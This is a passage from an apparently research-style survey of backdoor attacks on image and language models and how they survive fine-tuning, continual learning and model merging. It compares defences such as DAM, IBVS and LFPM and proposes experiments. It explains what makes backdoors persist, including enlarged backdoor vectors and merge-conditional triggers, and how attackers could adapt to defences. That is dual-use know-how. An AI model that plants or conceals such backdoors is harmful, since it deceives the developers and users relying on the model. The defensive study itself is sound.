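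This happens because the other CIFAR100 models restore much of the clean skill that the coefficient removed from the attacker's contribution, but not the backdoor. Restoring that skill leaves the weights closer to where they started.

The calculation leaves out several things:

- Task vectors vary in length. If the other five were 20 times as long as the attacker's, which is possible when only the attacker uses LoRA, the merge would move the model by about 13 times the length of the attacker's task vector.
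- A single distance for the whole network doesn't show which layers moved, or whether the backdoor's loss is sensitive to movement in that direction.
- TIES, RegMean and AdaMerging don't multiply every weight by one fixed coefficient.
- The approximation used earlier for the effect of a training step on the backdoor loss is reliable only for short moves, so it can't turn a distance this large into an ASR.

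### The three changes compared

| | Fine-tuning | Continual learning | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What weakens the backdoor | Clean steps that change the weights it uses | The same, over many tasks | A small coefficient, and interference from other contributors |
| What protects it | Weights that hardly move, or clean gradients that agree with the backdoor's | The same, plus limits on forgetting if the backdoor is tied to an old skill | A trigger that already affects the base model, or an enlarged backdoor vector |
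| Data used | Clean data for the new task | Clean data for each task, and old examples under replay | None in the basic methods; some use unlabelled inputs or statistics about them |
| What the attacker must anticipate | Which weights will move, and what the new data won't contain | The same, and preferably how the developer limits forgetting | The base model, and roughly how small the coefficient could be |
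| Can someone repeat it? | Yes, but more training on similar data may change little | Yes, it is repeated by design | Yes, and each merge with unrelated clean models shrinks the backdoor again |

The last row can make a large difference. Averaging a backdoored model with a clean one halves the backdoor vector, and doing this five times with unrelated models leaves about 3% of it. The model's advertised skill would shrink too, unless the clean models shared it. Clean fine-tuning doesn't shrink the backdoor at a fixed rate. Once the model fits the new data, the gradients become small, and the weights may stop moving while the backdoor still works.

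Merging is also the only one of the three changes that can carry a backdoor into a clean model when all the training data are clean. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* calls this backdoor transfer. In one experiment, a clean model for reading house numbers gave the attacker's answer on 36.24% of triggered images. Simple averaging with five other models, two of them backdoored, raised this to 73.15%.

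But averaging also reduced accuracy on ordinary house numbers from 96.30% to 66.04%, and a less accurate model will give the attacker's answer more often by mistake. The merging methods that kept accuracy above 90% had attack success rates of 38% to 46%. Much of the apparent transfer could therefore come from a general loss of accuracy.

### Which protections carry over?

The robot backdoor INFUSE owes its survival under fine-tuning to its location, which gives no protection when a merge scales every weight equally.

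An inherent trigger helps a backdoor survive merging, but clean training on the attacked task can remove the base model's response to that trigger. Fine-tuning the merged model on that task might therefore remove one of the two things a BadMerging backdoor relies on.

Enlarging the backdoor seems more likely to help it survive both merging and fine-tuning, since stronger backdoors survived fine-tuning better in the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues tested. But those backdoors were stronger because they had been trained more, and multiplying a finished vector may not have the same effect.

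The alignment that Cui and colleagues build into P-Trojan could help the backdoor survive some merges. A task vector is the sum of many training steps, so if clean steps on film reviews reinforce the backdoor, adding another contributor's film-review task vector might too. Task vectors from unrelated tasks would have little alignment with the backdoor, and the merging coefficient would still shrink it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

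### Fingerprints: the same behaviour under both changes

The most direct comparison comes from research on fingerprinting, in which developers plant a backdoor in their own language model. They train the model to give a particular response to a secret prompt. If someone else's model gives the same response, it is probably a copy. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the close connection between this technique and backdoor attacks. A thief might fine-tune or merge the stolen model, so researchers often test whether a fingerprint survives each. Their fingerprint success rate corresponds to ASR.

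*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several fingerprints in Mistral-7B. IF ties unusual instructions to a fixed reply. HashChain uses ordinary questions and gives each one its own reply. The paper's own method, also called DNF, responds only when a prompt has both a certain style, such as Shakespearean prose, and a certain choice of words.

In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested IF and HashChain (which they call Chain&Hash) on the same model. They merged it with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, as in the DNF experiments. Their own method trains the model to stop giving its usual answers to 100 chosen questions, and the missing answers are the fingerprint.

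The table combines the results from both papers. The merges use task arithmetic, and the share is the fingerprinted model's coefficient.

| Fingerprint | At release | After fine-tuning | Merged, share 0.5 | Merged, share 0.4 | Merged, share 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 50% | 0% |
| HashChain | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DNF, Shakespearean | 100% | 76–89% | 97% | 66% | 0% |
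| ForgetMark | 100% | 18–87% | 100% | 99% | 89% |

HashChain failed under both fine-tuning and merging. For the other three, the ranking under fine-tuning is roughly the reverse of the ranking under merging. Fine-tuning did not weaken IF, but merging at a share of 0.3 eliminated it, while ForgetMark remained at 89% at that share. After 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, ForgetMark fell to between 18% and 23%, depending on the measure.

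The reversal is suggestive, but it rests on very few cases. ForgetMark also went through more fine-tuning than the others. After 1,000 steps it scored 82% to 87%, close to DNF's 89% on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat. ForgetMark also isn't strictly a backdoor, because it succeeds when the model doesn't give a particular answer. Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that the model had only suppressed, but an ordinary backdoor has no earlier clean answer to its trigger that fine-tuning could restore in quite the same way. The IF percentages are coarse, because that fingerprint has only eight prompts.

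Xu and colleagues are more optimistic in the DNF paper. They report that the Shakespearean version resists fine-tuning better than a version based on computer code, which matches their merging results. Their numbers support this for only one of the two fine-tuning datasets. After fine-tuning on Dolly, an instruction dataset, the Shakespearean version scored 76% and the code version 34%. After UltraChat, the Shakespearean version scored 89% and the code version 98%. The code fingerprint's survival on one dataset was therefore a poor guide even to its survival on another.

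#### Differences within merging

The merging algorithm can matter as much as the choice between merging and fine-tuning. At a share of 0.1, ForgetMark had 2% under task arithmetic and 100% under TIES, and IF had 0% and 62.5%. HashChain had the higher rate under task arithmetic, with 90% at a share of 0.9, compared with 10% under TIES.

TIES may protect some fingerprints through its trimming. If it removes the other model's entry for a weight, the fingerprinted model's entry can remain at full strength even when that model's share of the merge is small. HashChain may depend on many small entries that TIES removes. Neither paper tests these explanations. The more recent *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) found that several existing fingerprints deteriorated sharply under TIES, so TIES does not reliably preserve fingerprints.

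Survival also depends on the model that carries the fingerprint. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging LLaMA2-7B with a mathematics model quickly erased IF, although IF had survived an equal merge in Mistral. According to *CTCC* (2025), IF also failed after fine-tuning in LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. IF did well under both changes in Mistral but badly under both in LLaMA2, which is some evidence that a backdoor learned firmly in one model may be robust more generally. Even so, survival within Mistral still differed between kinds of change.

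Survival carries over better when the changes resemble each other. *SRAF* (2025) optimises a prompt to produce a chosen answer and checks it against several related models. Prompts optimised using a pruned model also worked better after merges that drop part of each task vector, such as DARE merges. The paper suggests that the prompts came to rely on large weights that both pruning and merging tend to keep, which is plausible but still a conjecture. *CTCC* found that a fingerprint called ProFLingo was fairly stable under merging and fine-tuning but resisted pruning poorly.

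### One change after another

Real models often go through several changes, but few experiments follow a backdoor through more than one. Yuan and colleagues took a merged language model containing their Merge Hijacking backdoor, fine-tuned it on 100 clean examples from each of its three tasks, then pruned 20% of every layer. The attack success rate stayed at 100% after each step.

This shows that a backdoor can survive a merge and some later fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning was light. Scores on the three tasks changed by less than one percentage point, so the weights may hardly have moved. Yuan and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to its enlarged and thinned-out vector, which they say other task vectors don't disturb. That explains surviving the merge better than it explains surviving the fine-tuning.

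*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* applied pruning and similar repairs to merged CLIP models. When the models for two satellite-image tasks had backdoors, the best ordinary merge left an average ASR of 66.12% on those tasks. Three repairs brought it to about 62%. Clean models gave the attacker's answer on 33.24% of the triggered images, so the backdoors accounted for only about half of the 66.12%, and the repairs removed little of that.

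The result was quite different when the backdoors were in the models for handwritten digits and cars. The best merge alone reduced ASR to 11.68%, almost exactly the clean models' 11.59%, so the repairs had nothing left to remove. The attack method was largely the same, so the attacked task must have strongly influenced whether the backdoor survived the merge.

The order of the changes also matters. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* tested fine-tuning before and after merging on a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is merged. Fine-tuning the merged model cut the attack success rate to 25% or less, while fine-tuning the attacker's model before merging activated the backdoor without removing it.

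The displacement formula suggests one reason why fine-tuning might work better after a merge. If a user fine-tunes first and moves the weights by δ, the merged model contains

λ(τ_adv + δ)

If fine-tuning comes before merging, the coefficient λ shrinks the repair δ along with the backdoor. If the user merges first, the attacker's part is λτ_adv, and the later fine-tuning adds δ at full strength. With λ at 0.3, the same δ is then more than three times as large relative to the backdoor. Real fine-tuning wouldn't produce the same δ from two different starting points, so this is a reason to expect the order to matter, not an estimate of how much.

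### Merging as a way to learn continually

Some researchers now use merging to add new skills to a model over time. In continual merging, finished models arrive one by one, and the developer combines each with the result of the previous merges. *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution* (2026) writes a step as

θ_merged⁽ᵗ⁾ = F(θ_base; θ_merged⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, θ⁽ᵗ⁾)

where θ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the newly arrived model and F is the merging method. The step uses no training and no data. Merging everything at once usually gives the same result in any order, but *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (2025) points out that this may no longer hold when each merge builds on the last.

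For a backdoor, the order could decide the outcome. Suppose a developer averages each new model equally with the current merged one. After six models, their shares are:

| Order of arrival | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the final model | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the earlier toy example, the backdoor needed a share above 0.4, so it would work only if the attacker's model arrived last, and it would stop working once another clean model arrived. The developer can avoid unequal shares by giving the t-th model a weight of 1/t, which gives each of the six models a share of one sixth. If the developer instead adds every task vector with a fixed coefficient of 0.3, later models don't scale the backdoor down and can weaken it only through interference.

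A malicious model may also be harder to remove after continual merging than after ordinary merging. In the setting that *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) describes, developers don't go back to earlier models. If they later find out that one was malicious, they may no longer have the separate models needed to redo the merge without it.

#### When training and merging alternate

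Other methods train the model on each new task before merging. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) compares parallel and sequential merging. Parallel merging trains a separate model for each task from the same base and then combines the models. Sequential merging trains one model on the tasks in turn and, after each task, merges the versions from before and after that task. Like sequential merging, the method in *Revitalizing the Beginning* (2026) starts each task from the model produced by the previous task.

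Sequential merging could protect an old backdoor. If μ is the weight of the newly trained version, the result is

θ_new = (1 − μ)θ_before + μθ_after = θ_before + μ(θ_after − θ_before)

A backdoor planted during an earlier task is already in θ_before, so the merge shortens the move that clean training made without taking the model back towards the clean base. With μ at 0.5, the model moves half as far from θ_before, and near a minimum of the backdoor loss, that raises the loss only about a quarter as much.

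A backdoor planted during the current task is in θ_after but not in θ_before, so the same merge halves it. Merging would therefore weaken a new backdoor while protecting an old one. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* also combines merging with replay, which could further protect a backdoor tied to an old skill. There doesn't seem to be a published test of any backdoor under continual merging, so these are predictions from the arithmetic.

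### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test the same backdoor under fine-tuning, continual learning and merging. The fingerprint papers test fine-tuning and merging separately, usually on different data, and the main studies of backdoors in continual learning don't test merging.

A good experiment would use the same data for all three changes. Researchers could choose one base model and six tasks, and plant a backdoor in a model for the first task. They would then:

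1. fine-tune this model on one of the other five tasks;
2. train it on all five in turn, with and without EWC and replay;
3. merge it with five clean models, each fine-tuned separately on one of those tasks.

Researchers would need perhaps twenty backdoors that differ in trigger, location, size and gradient alignment to establish whether surviving one kind of change predicts surviving another, since four or five are too few. They should count only the attacker's exact answer as a success. They should also put a clean model through the same changes and test it with the same trigger, so that they don't mistake inherent weaknesses or general damage for a surviving backdoor.

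To separate the effects of distance and direction, researchers could measure ASR at points along the straight line from the backdoored weights to each of the three final models, as Pham and colleagues did for fine-tuning. If distance matters more, a backdoor should fail after about the same distance on all three lines. If direction matters more, an ordinary backdoor should fail after a shorter distance on the line towards the merged model.

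The researchers should also test both orders, fine-tuning the merged model and merging the fine-tuned one, with the same number of training steps each time. Including a P-Trojan backdoor would test the prediction about alignment, as long as some of the merges contain other models for the attacked task.

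## Which defences work in each setting?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to work with whatever else is available: data, control over training, or other models for comparison.

| Setting | Data | Control over training | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples of the new task, usually without the trigger | All of the later training | Often the base model |
| Continual learning | Labelled examples of each new task, and perhaps replayed old ones | Every later update, including the method that limits forgetting | Earlier versions of the same model |
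| Merging | Often only unlabelled inputs | None over the contributed models | Several models from one base, and the base itself |

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* argues that the lack of labelled data makes defence harder in merging. The defender does lack labelled data for the contributors' own tasks, but can still download labelled images of other things, and one of the merging defences below relies on them.

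### Cleaning a single model

The simplest defence is to try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. A higher learning rate often helps, but some backdoors built to persist, such as P-Trojan, can survive clean fine-tuning intact.

Another approach is to prune the model before fine-tuning it. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, removes the neurons that hardly respond, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. This suits a backdoor like the one in the BadNets traffic-sign model, where some neurons were active only when a sticker was present. It is much less suited to Guo and colleagues' attack on a single task, which ties the backdoor to the neurons that the task needs most, because removing those neurons would also harm the model's performance on the task.

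Unlearning methods try to supply what clean data lack, which is examples that contradict the backdoor. I-BAU, a widely used one, searches for a single small change p that causes the most errors when added to every clean image. It then trains the model to give the right answers despite that change, and repeats both steps:

min over θ, max over p: average loss of the model θ on (xᵢ + p, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a clean image and yᵢ its correct label. If p activates the same weights as the real trigger, training against p also weakens the backdoor. If it doesn't, the backdoor may survive, much as the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training on prompts that lacked the real trigger. The search covers only small changes to the input, so it could easily miss triggers such as a blue mug in a robot's view or an input of a certain length. Guo and colleagues report that both of their continual-learning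 attacks evaded I-BAU.

SAU, a related method, trains a model against altered images that fool both the backdoored model and the copy under repair. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to merged CLIP models in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, with mixed results. SAU reduced the ASR of LoBAM from 86.12% to 7.30%, but that of BadMerging only from 98.42% to 63.00%. Average accuracy fell by 9 points in the LoBAM test and almost 17 in the BadMerging test.

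SAU was one of the three repairs mentioned earlier that removed little of the backdoors from merged CLIP models in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect*. The paper attributes this to the methods' need for high-quality labelled data. But accuracy hardly changed either, so the repairs may have changed the models too little. Zhu and colleagues' version of SAU had a much larger effect on both the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities.

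### What to do about replayed data

In continual learning, a defender who cleans the model also has to remove any poisoned examples from the replay memory. Otherwise, the next update will start to rebuild the backdoor.

Dropping replay weakened P-Trojan in the larger Qwen model, but most triggered inputs still produced the attacker's answer. The model also became somewhat worse at classifying film reviews.

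A better option may be to keep the old examples but label them again, using people or a model from an independent source. This turns a poisoned example into a counterexample, because it now pairs the trigger with the right answer. If a fraction q of the replay memory contains the trigger, and the defender corrects all of those labels, the gradient rule from the continual-learning section becomes

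change in backdoor loss ≈ −η [g_b · g_new + (1 − q)(g_b · g_old) + q(g_b · g_fix)]

Here g_fix is the gradient for giving the correct answer on triggered inputs. It will normally point against g_b, so the last term raises the backdoor loss. With the attacker's labels, the same term lowered it.

Correcting only some of the labels may not be enough, because a backdoor can survive some counterexamples, as Wen and colleagues' length trigger did. Relabelling also does not stop a clean-label attack, because the poisoned examples already have the right labels.

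Other precautions depend on how the memory became poisoned. A cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the data change) can reveal later tampering with stored examples, but not examples that were poisoned before they were stored. With generative replay, the defender has to retrain the generator on checked data, since Zhong and colleagues found that it can learn to generate the trigger. A developer who uses EWC can recompute the importance of each weight on checked data, so that the penalty no longer protects weights used only to detect the trigger. These measures are inferred from how the training methods work and still need testing against backdoors built to persist.

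### Three defences designed for merging

The simplest repair is to merge the suspicious model with enough clean ones, but this can fail against attacks designed for merging. DAM, IBVS and LFPM are more elaborate defences, and their requirements differ:

| Defence | What the defender needs | What it assumes about the attack | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | Contributed models, a clean base model, unlabelled inputs for every task | An artificial change to the input can reveal the weights that the backdoor uses | No |
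| IBVS | The base model and any labelled dataset | The unknown backdoor resembles one that the defender plants | No |
| LFPM | The merged model, a clean base model and labelled public images | A learned addition to the input can imitate the trigger's effect on the model's features | Yes, with one kind of adapted attack |

#### DAM: masking the task vectors

Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), from *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect*, tries to find the parts of the task vectors that carry backdoors and return those weights to their values in the base model. It does this with a mask m, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry for each weight:

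θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢ (m ⊙ τᵢ) / (average of m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of the task vector τᵢ by the matching entry of m. Where an entry of m is 0, the base model's weight is restored. Dividing by the average of m makes up for the overall shrinkage, as in DARE.

DAM repeats three steps:

1. It learns the merging coefficients λᵢ from unlabelled test images, as AdaMerging does.
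2. For each task, it searches for one change Δᵢ to add to all the images, as a stand-in for an unknown trigger.
3. It adjusts the mask to reduce the loss on both ordinary and altered images.

The third step minimises

Σ [loss on task i's images + w × loss on the same images with Δᵢ added]

A larger w gives more importance to safety. The paper describes two masks, one to reduce interference between tasks and one to find backdoors, but its implementation uses a single mask for both purposes and trains it with both losses.

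It is unclear how this removes a backdoor. The images have no labels, so DAM uses entropy as its loss, which is low when the model's predictions are confident. In the published algorithm, the search for Δᵢ and the adjustment of the mask both reduce this loss. Neither step checks whether the predictions are right, so a model that confidently gives the attacker's answer on every altered image would also have a low loss.

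The main test merged six CLIP models, two of which had backdoors. One of these classified aerial photographs from the RESISC45 dataset, and the other classified satellite images from EuroSAT. Concrete, the ordinary merging method with the highest average accuracy, also learns a mask but doesn't check for backdoors.

| Model | ASR, RESISC45 | ASR, EuroSAT | Average accuracy, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
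| Separate clean models | 42.11% | 24.37% | 91.19% |
| AdaMerging | 54.87% | 91.51% | 85.47% |
| Concrete | 45.98% | 95.67% | 85.93% |
| DAM | 43.38% | 85.56% | 85.23% |

DAM reduced ASR on both tasks with little loss of average accuracy. On RESISC45, Concrete had already brought ASR close to a clean model's, so DAM had little room to reduce it further. On EuroSAT, the backdoor still worked on most images after DAM.

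The pattern was similar with four backdoored models. DAM's average ASR on the attacked tasks was 33.95%, compared with 44.51% for Concrete and 22.41% for clean models. DAM's ASR was 82.63% on EuroSAT, but no higher than a clean model's on the other three tasks.

The average drop in accuracy was small, but the drop on cars was larger. When two of the merged models were backdoored, accuracy on cars was 69.26% under DAM and 74.95% under Concrete, even though the car model was clean. DAM applies the same mask to every task vector, so resetting a weight in the attacker's task vector also resets it in all the others.

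Adding clean models for the attacked tasks lowered ASR more than DAM did alone. With one extra clean model for each of the two attacked tasks, plain averaging had an average ASR of 29.51% over all six tasks, compared with 35.77% for DAM without the extra models. DAM with the extra models had 24.52%, about the same as the 24.78% for clean separate models, which is the level expected without a backdoor.

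The paper also combined DAM with BadMerging, and average ASR rose only slightly, from 35.77% to 36.35% with two backdoored models. However, BadMerging was not adapted to DAM, and a six-task average is weak evidence of how well any one trigger works. The test also does not resolve the basic difficulty that inherent triggers exploit a weakness in the base model, which resetting weights to their base values would restore.

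#### IBVS: subtracting a backdoor the defender made

If adding a backdoor vector plants a backdoor, subtracting it should remove the backdoor. The defender doesn't have the attacker's vector, so Pawlak and colleagues use a substitute. In Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), the defender:

1. chooses a simple trigger, such as a white square;
2. fine-tunes one model with a backdoor for that trigger and one without, both from the shared base model;
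3. subtracts the clean model from the backdoored one to get a backdoor vector;
4. subtracts a multiple of this vector from the merged model.

With μ as the amount to subtract, the result is

θ_repaired = θ_merged − μ(θ_square − θ_clean)

This defence relies on different backdoor vectors being partly similar. On CIFAR100, the measured cosine similarity between the vectors for injected and inherent triggers was close to 0.5. At a similarity of 0.5, subtracting a defender's vector of length 1 removes 0.5 in the direction of the attacker's vector, but also moves the model by 0.87 at right angles to it. Most of the change is therefore unrelated to the attacker's backdoor and could harm ordinary performance.

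Pawlak and colleagues tested IBVS against BadMerging by merging one backdoored model with nine clean ones for the same task:

| Amount subtracted | ASR, CIFAR100 | Accuracy, CIFAR100 | ASR, ImageNet100 | Accuracy, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.29% | 89.74% | 84.01% | 85.91% |
| 0.1 | 25.60% | 89.82% | 78.84% | 85.93% |
| 0.3 | 20.65% | 89.58% | 66.83% | 85.53% |
| 0.5 | 11.10% | 89.06% | 50.74% | 85.20% |

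The rows for 0.1 and 0.3 use the white square, and the last row comes from a separate test. IBVS clearly weakened the backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than one point, but on ImageNet100 the attack still succeeded about half the time.

IBVS did much less against the same paper's strengthened attack. Subtracting 0.3 reduced ASR only from 97.21% to 94.69% on CIFAR100, and from 99.99% to 99.83% on ImageNet100. One would expect this if the attacker can enlarge a backdoor vector more than the defender can safely subtract. The attacker in this test wasn't trying to evade IBVS specifically. An attacker who was trying to evade it might look for a backdoor vector at right angles to those of simple patches.

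Subtracting more can sharply reduce accuracy, and it does not always lower ASR. Zhu and colleagues tested IBVS with a coefficient of 2.0, far above the values in the table, on a merge of models for six tasks. Against BadMerging, ASR fell from 98.42% to 64.18%, but average accuracy also fell, from 63.62% to 42.85%. IBVS worked better against LoBAM, reducing ASR from 86.12% to 8.56%, though accuracy again fell by almost 20 points. On the larger ViT-L/14 model, the ASR of BadMerging rose from 85.01% to 90.26%. These results are better evidence about heavy subtraction than about IBVS as its inventors use it.

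Pawlak and colleagues say that IBVS needs almost no extra computation, but Zhu and colleagues found that it took about 3.7 hours because the defender has to train two models. The defender could reuse the resulting vector for other merges with the same base model, so the computation per merge might be low. Pawlak and colleagues present IBVS as a simple baseline for further research, not as a robust solution, and the results fit that description.

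#### LFPM: training a model against the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues' method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains an additional model to resist the backdoor and mixes it with the suspicious merge:

θ_repaired = (1 − α)θ_merged + αθ_anti

They set α to 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM.

To train θ_anti, the defender first takes 10,000 labelled images from ImageNet, which need not belong to the contributors' tasks. LFPM then works in three stages.

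LFPM first separates the directions in the merged model's features that are useful for recognising the ImageNet images from 16 directions that are of little use for this. It looks for signs of a backdoor in those 16. The separation can only be approximate, because a trigger must move the features at least partly in directions that matter to some class to change the model's answer.

Next, LFPM learns a visual prompt, a small set of extra inputs that it adds to every image. The prompt must push the merged model's features far in the 16 suspicious directions, and to roughly the same place for every image, as a trigger would. It must also leave the useful part of the base model's features mostly unchanged. The prompt then serves as a substitute for the trigger, without the defender having to reconstruct the actual patch.

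Finally, LFPM trains θ_anti to give correct answers both with and without this prompt. A version of θ_anti that worked well alone might stop working when mixed with the backdoored merge, so LFPM also trains on mixtures. It could mix the weights at every step, but it mixes the two models' features instead, relying on an approximation called cross-task linearity:

features of [(1 − α)θ_merged + αθ_anti] ≈ (1 − α) × features of θ_merged + α × features of θ_anti

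If the features change smoothly with the weights, the error in this approximation is at most

α(1 − α) × curvature × distance² / 2

The error limit depends on the distance between the two sets of weights and on an upper limit for the curvature along the line joining them. It is largest at α = 0.5 and almost two thirds lower at α = 0.9. LFPM therefore trains on mixtures with α between 0.9 and 1.

Zhu and colleagues found that after training, the approximation held only when α was about 0.6 or more, but they used 0.5 in their main experiment, against BadMerging. The method still worked, so the theory can't fully explain why.

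In the main test, the attacker supplied the CIFAR100 model and targeted the Acura class in another contributor's car task. ASR is measured on the car task, and accuracy is averaged over all six tasks. SAM and PAM are methods that steer training towards flat regions of the loss. Zhu and colleagues gave them the same visual prompt as LFPM.

| Defence | ASR, BadMerging | Accuracy, BadMerging | ASR, LoBAM | Accuracy, LoBAM |
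|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42% | 63.62% | 86.12% | 58.36% |
| SAM | 10.03% | 40.55% | 3.18% | 53.66% |
| PAM | 4.42% | 46.72% | 3.07% | 52.19% |
| LFPM | 0.49% | 58.67% | 3.84% | 54.45% |

Against BadMerging, LFPM almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 5 points. SAM and PAM also greatly reduced ASR, so much of the benefit may come from training on the prompt. LFPM's main advantage over them was preserving ordinary performance much better. Against LoBAM, the three methods performed similarly, with LFPM having a slightly higher ASR than the other two and the best accuracy.

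LFPM also seems to have repaired the weakness that BadMerging exploits. It brought the ASR below 1%, whereas a defence that removed only the attacker's weights could have left it very high, because the trigger made even a clean, unmerged car model classify 79.31% of images as an Acura.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks. On CIFAR100, scenes and pets, accuracy changed by less than half a point. It fell from 62.16% to 45.66% on EuroSAT's satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on traffic signs, perhaps because these images look least like ImageNet photographs. A defender who needs the model to recognise traffic signs might not accept that loss, and could try adding some labelled signs to the training images.

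LFPM did well in most of the other tests against BadMerging. ASR was around 1% after simple averaging and TIES, and 0.89% on ViT-L/14. With two attackers in the same merge, ASR was 0.68% on one target task and 9.84% on the other. The second task had ten classes, and a clean model gave the target answer on 10.56% of triggered images, so the 9.84% isn't evidence of a surviving backdoor.

The choice of α is harder to assess. A real defender doesn't know which attack to expect, although they may know whether the contributors used LoRA, which is how the two attacks in these experiments differed. Zhu and colleagues also measured total ASR across the whole range of α, and LFPM had the lowest total of all the defences for both attacks. A poor choice of α would therefore probably do less damage with LFPM than with the other defences.

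#### An attacker who knows about LFPM

Zhu and colleagues adapted BadMerging in two ways. They tried to make the features of triggered images resemble those of clean images of the target class, so that the two would be harder for LFPM to separate. They also trained the backdoor to work on mixtures of triggered and clean features.

| Defence | ASR, BadMerging | ASR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42% | 99.96% |
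| IBVS | 64.18% | 80.06% |
| SAU | 63.00% | 99.20% |
| SAM | 10.03% | 32.30% |
| PAM | 4.42% | 18.14% |
| LFPM | 0.49% | 2.38% |

LFPM held up well, but against only one adapted attack. The attack's formula may also contain a mistake. The attacker is supposed to increase the similarity between triggered and target-class features, but the printed loss adds that similarity, so minimising the loss would make the features less similar. The code may use the correct sign, or the symbol may stand for distance.

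An attacker who knew about LFPM could also run it on practice merges and change the backdoor until more of it survived. This looks feasible, since ImageNet is public and LFPM took about 19 minutes to run in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Until researchers try such an attack, 2.38% is better read as the result of one good attempt than as an upper limit.

### Checking before or after the merge

An ordinary backdoor should be easier to detect if the defender checks each contributed model before the merge, while the backdoor is still at full strength. The defender also then knows whose model to reject.

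Checking each model before merging can reject a model whose backdoor the merge would have removed, or pass models that are harmful only when combined. Checking the merged model avoids both problems but doesn't identify the contributor responsible.

Repairs can also be made before, during or after the merge. Cleaning every contributed model beforehand takes more work as the number of models grows, and the merging coefficient then shrinks each repair. LFPM works on the finished merge, so its running time doesn't depend on how many models went into it. DAM acts during the merge and needs all the task vectors. The DAM paper suggests that repairs such as SAU do worse because they start from a model already optimised for performance alone. LFPM is evidence against this as a general rule, since it also starts from a finished merge and removes far more of the backdoor in its own tests.

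A defender could sensibly combine the two by scanning the contributed models, merging those that pass, testing the result, and applying a repair such as LFPM if they still have doubts. They should then measure accuracy on each task separately, since an average can hide losses like the one LFPM caused on satellite images.

### Do these defences work for language models?

The papers on DAM, IBVS and LFPM test them only on versions of CLIP. For merged language models, most of the evidence is about simpler repairs, such as averaging with clean models and fine-tuning after the merge. These removed or weakened some backdoors, but the Merge Hijacking backdoor survived a merge with two clean models and light fine-tuning.

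Pawlak and colleagues also point to a defence designed for language models in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as finding conflicts between task vectors and using them to cancel a backdoor. This is closer to LFPM than to IBVS, because the defender adds something that works against the backdoor rather than trying to subtract a copy of it.

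IBVS would be the easiest of the three merging defences to adapt to language models. A defender could plant a rare-word backdoor in a model, compute the backdoor's vector and subtract it from the merged model. Whether this would help depends on how similar backdoor vectors are across text triggers and malicious outputs. The image experiments compared patches that all caused misclassification. In language models, one backdoor may respond to a rare word and another to the length of the input, and their outputs may have nothing in common.

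To work on text, DAM would need a different way to imitate triggers, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. The defender could instead alter the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Entropy could be an even less reliable guide than it is for images, since a model that has learned to repeat one malicious sentence will give each word in it a very high probability.

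LFPM's learned prompts have a natural counterpart in text, but the method relies on labelled images and a fixed set of classes to divide features. Many requests to a chat model have no single correct answer, so it is harder to identify which feature directions the legitimate task needs. Memory is also an obstacle, because LFPM used nearly 11 gigabytes on the small CLIP model and language models such as Llama-3-8B are many times larger. Zhu and colleagues suggest using LoRA to reduce memory use.
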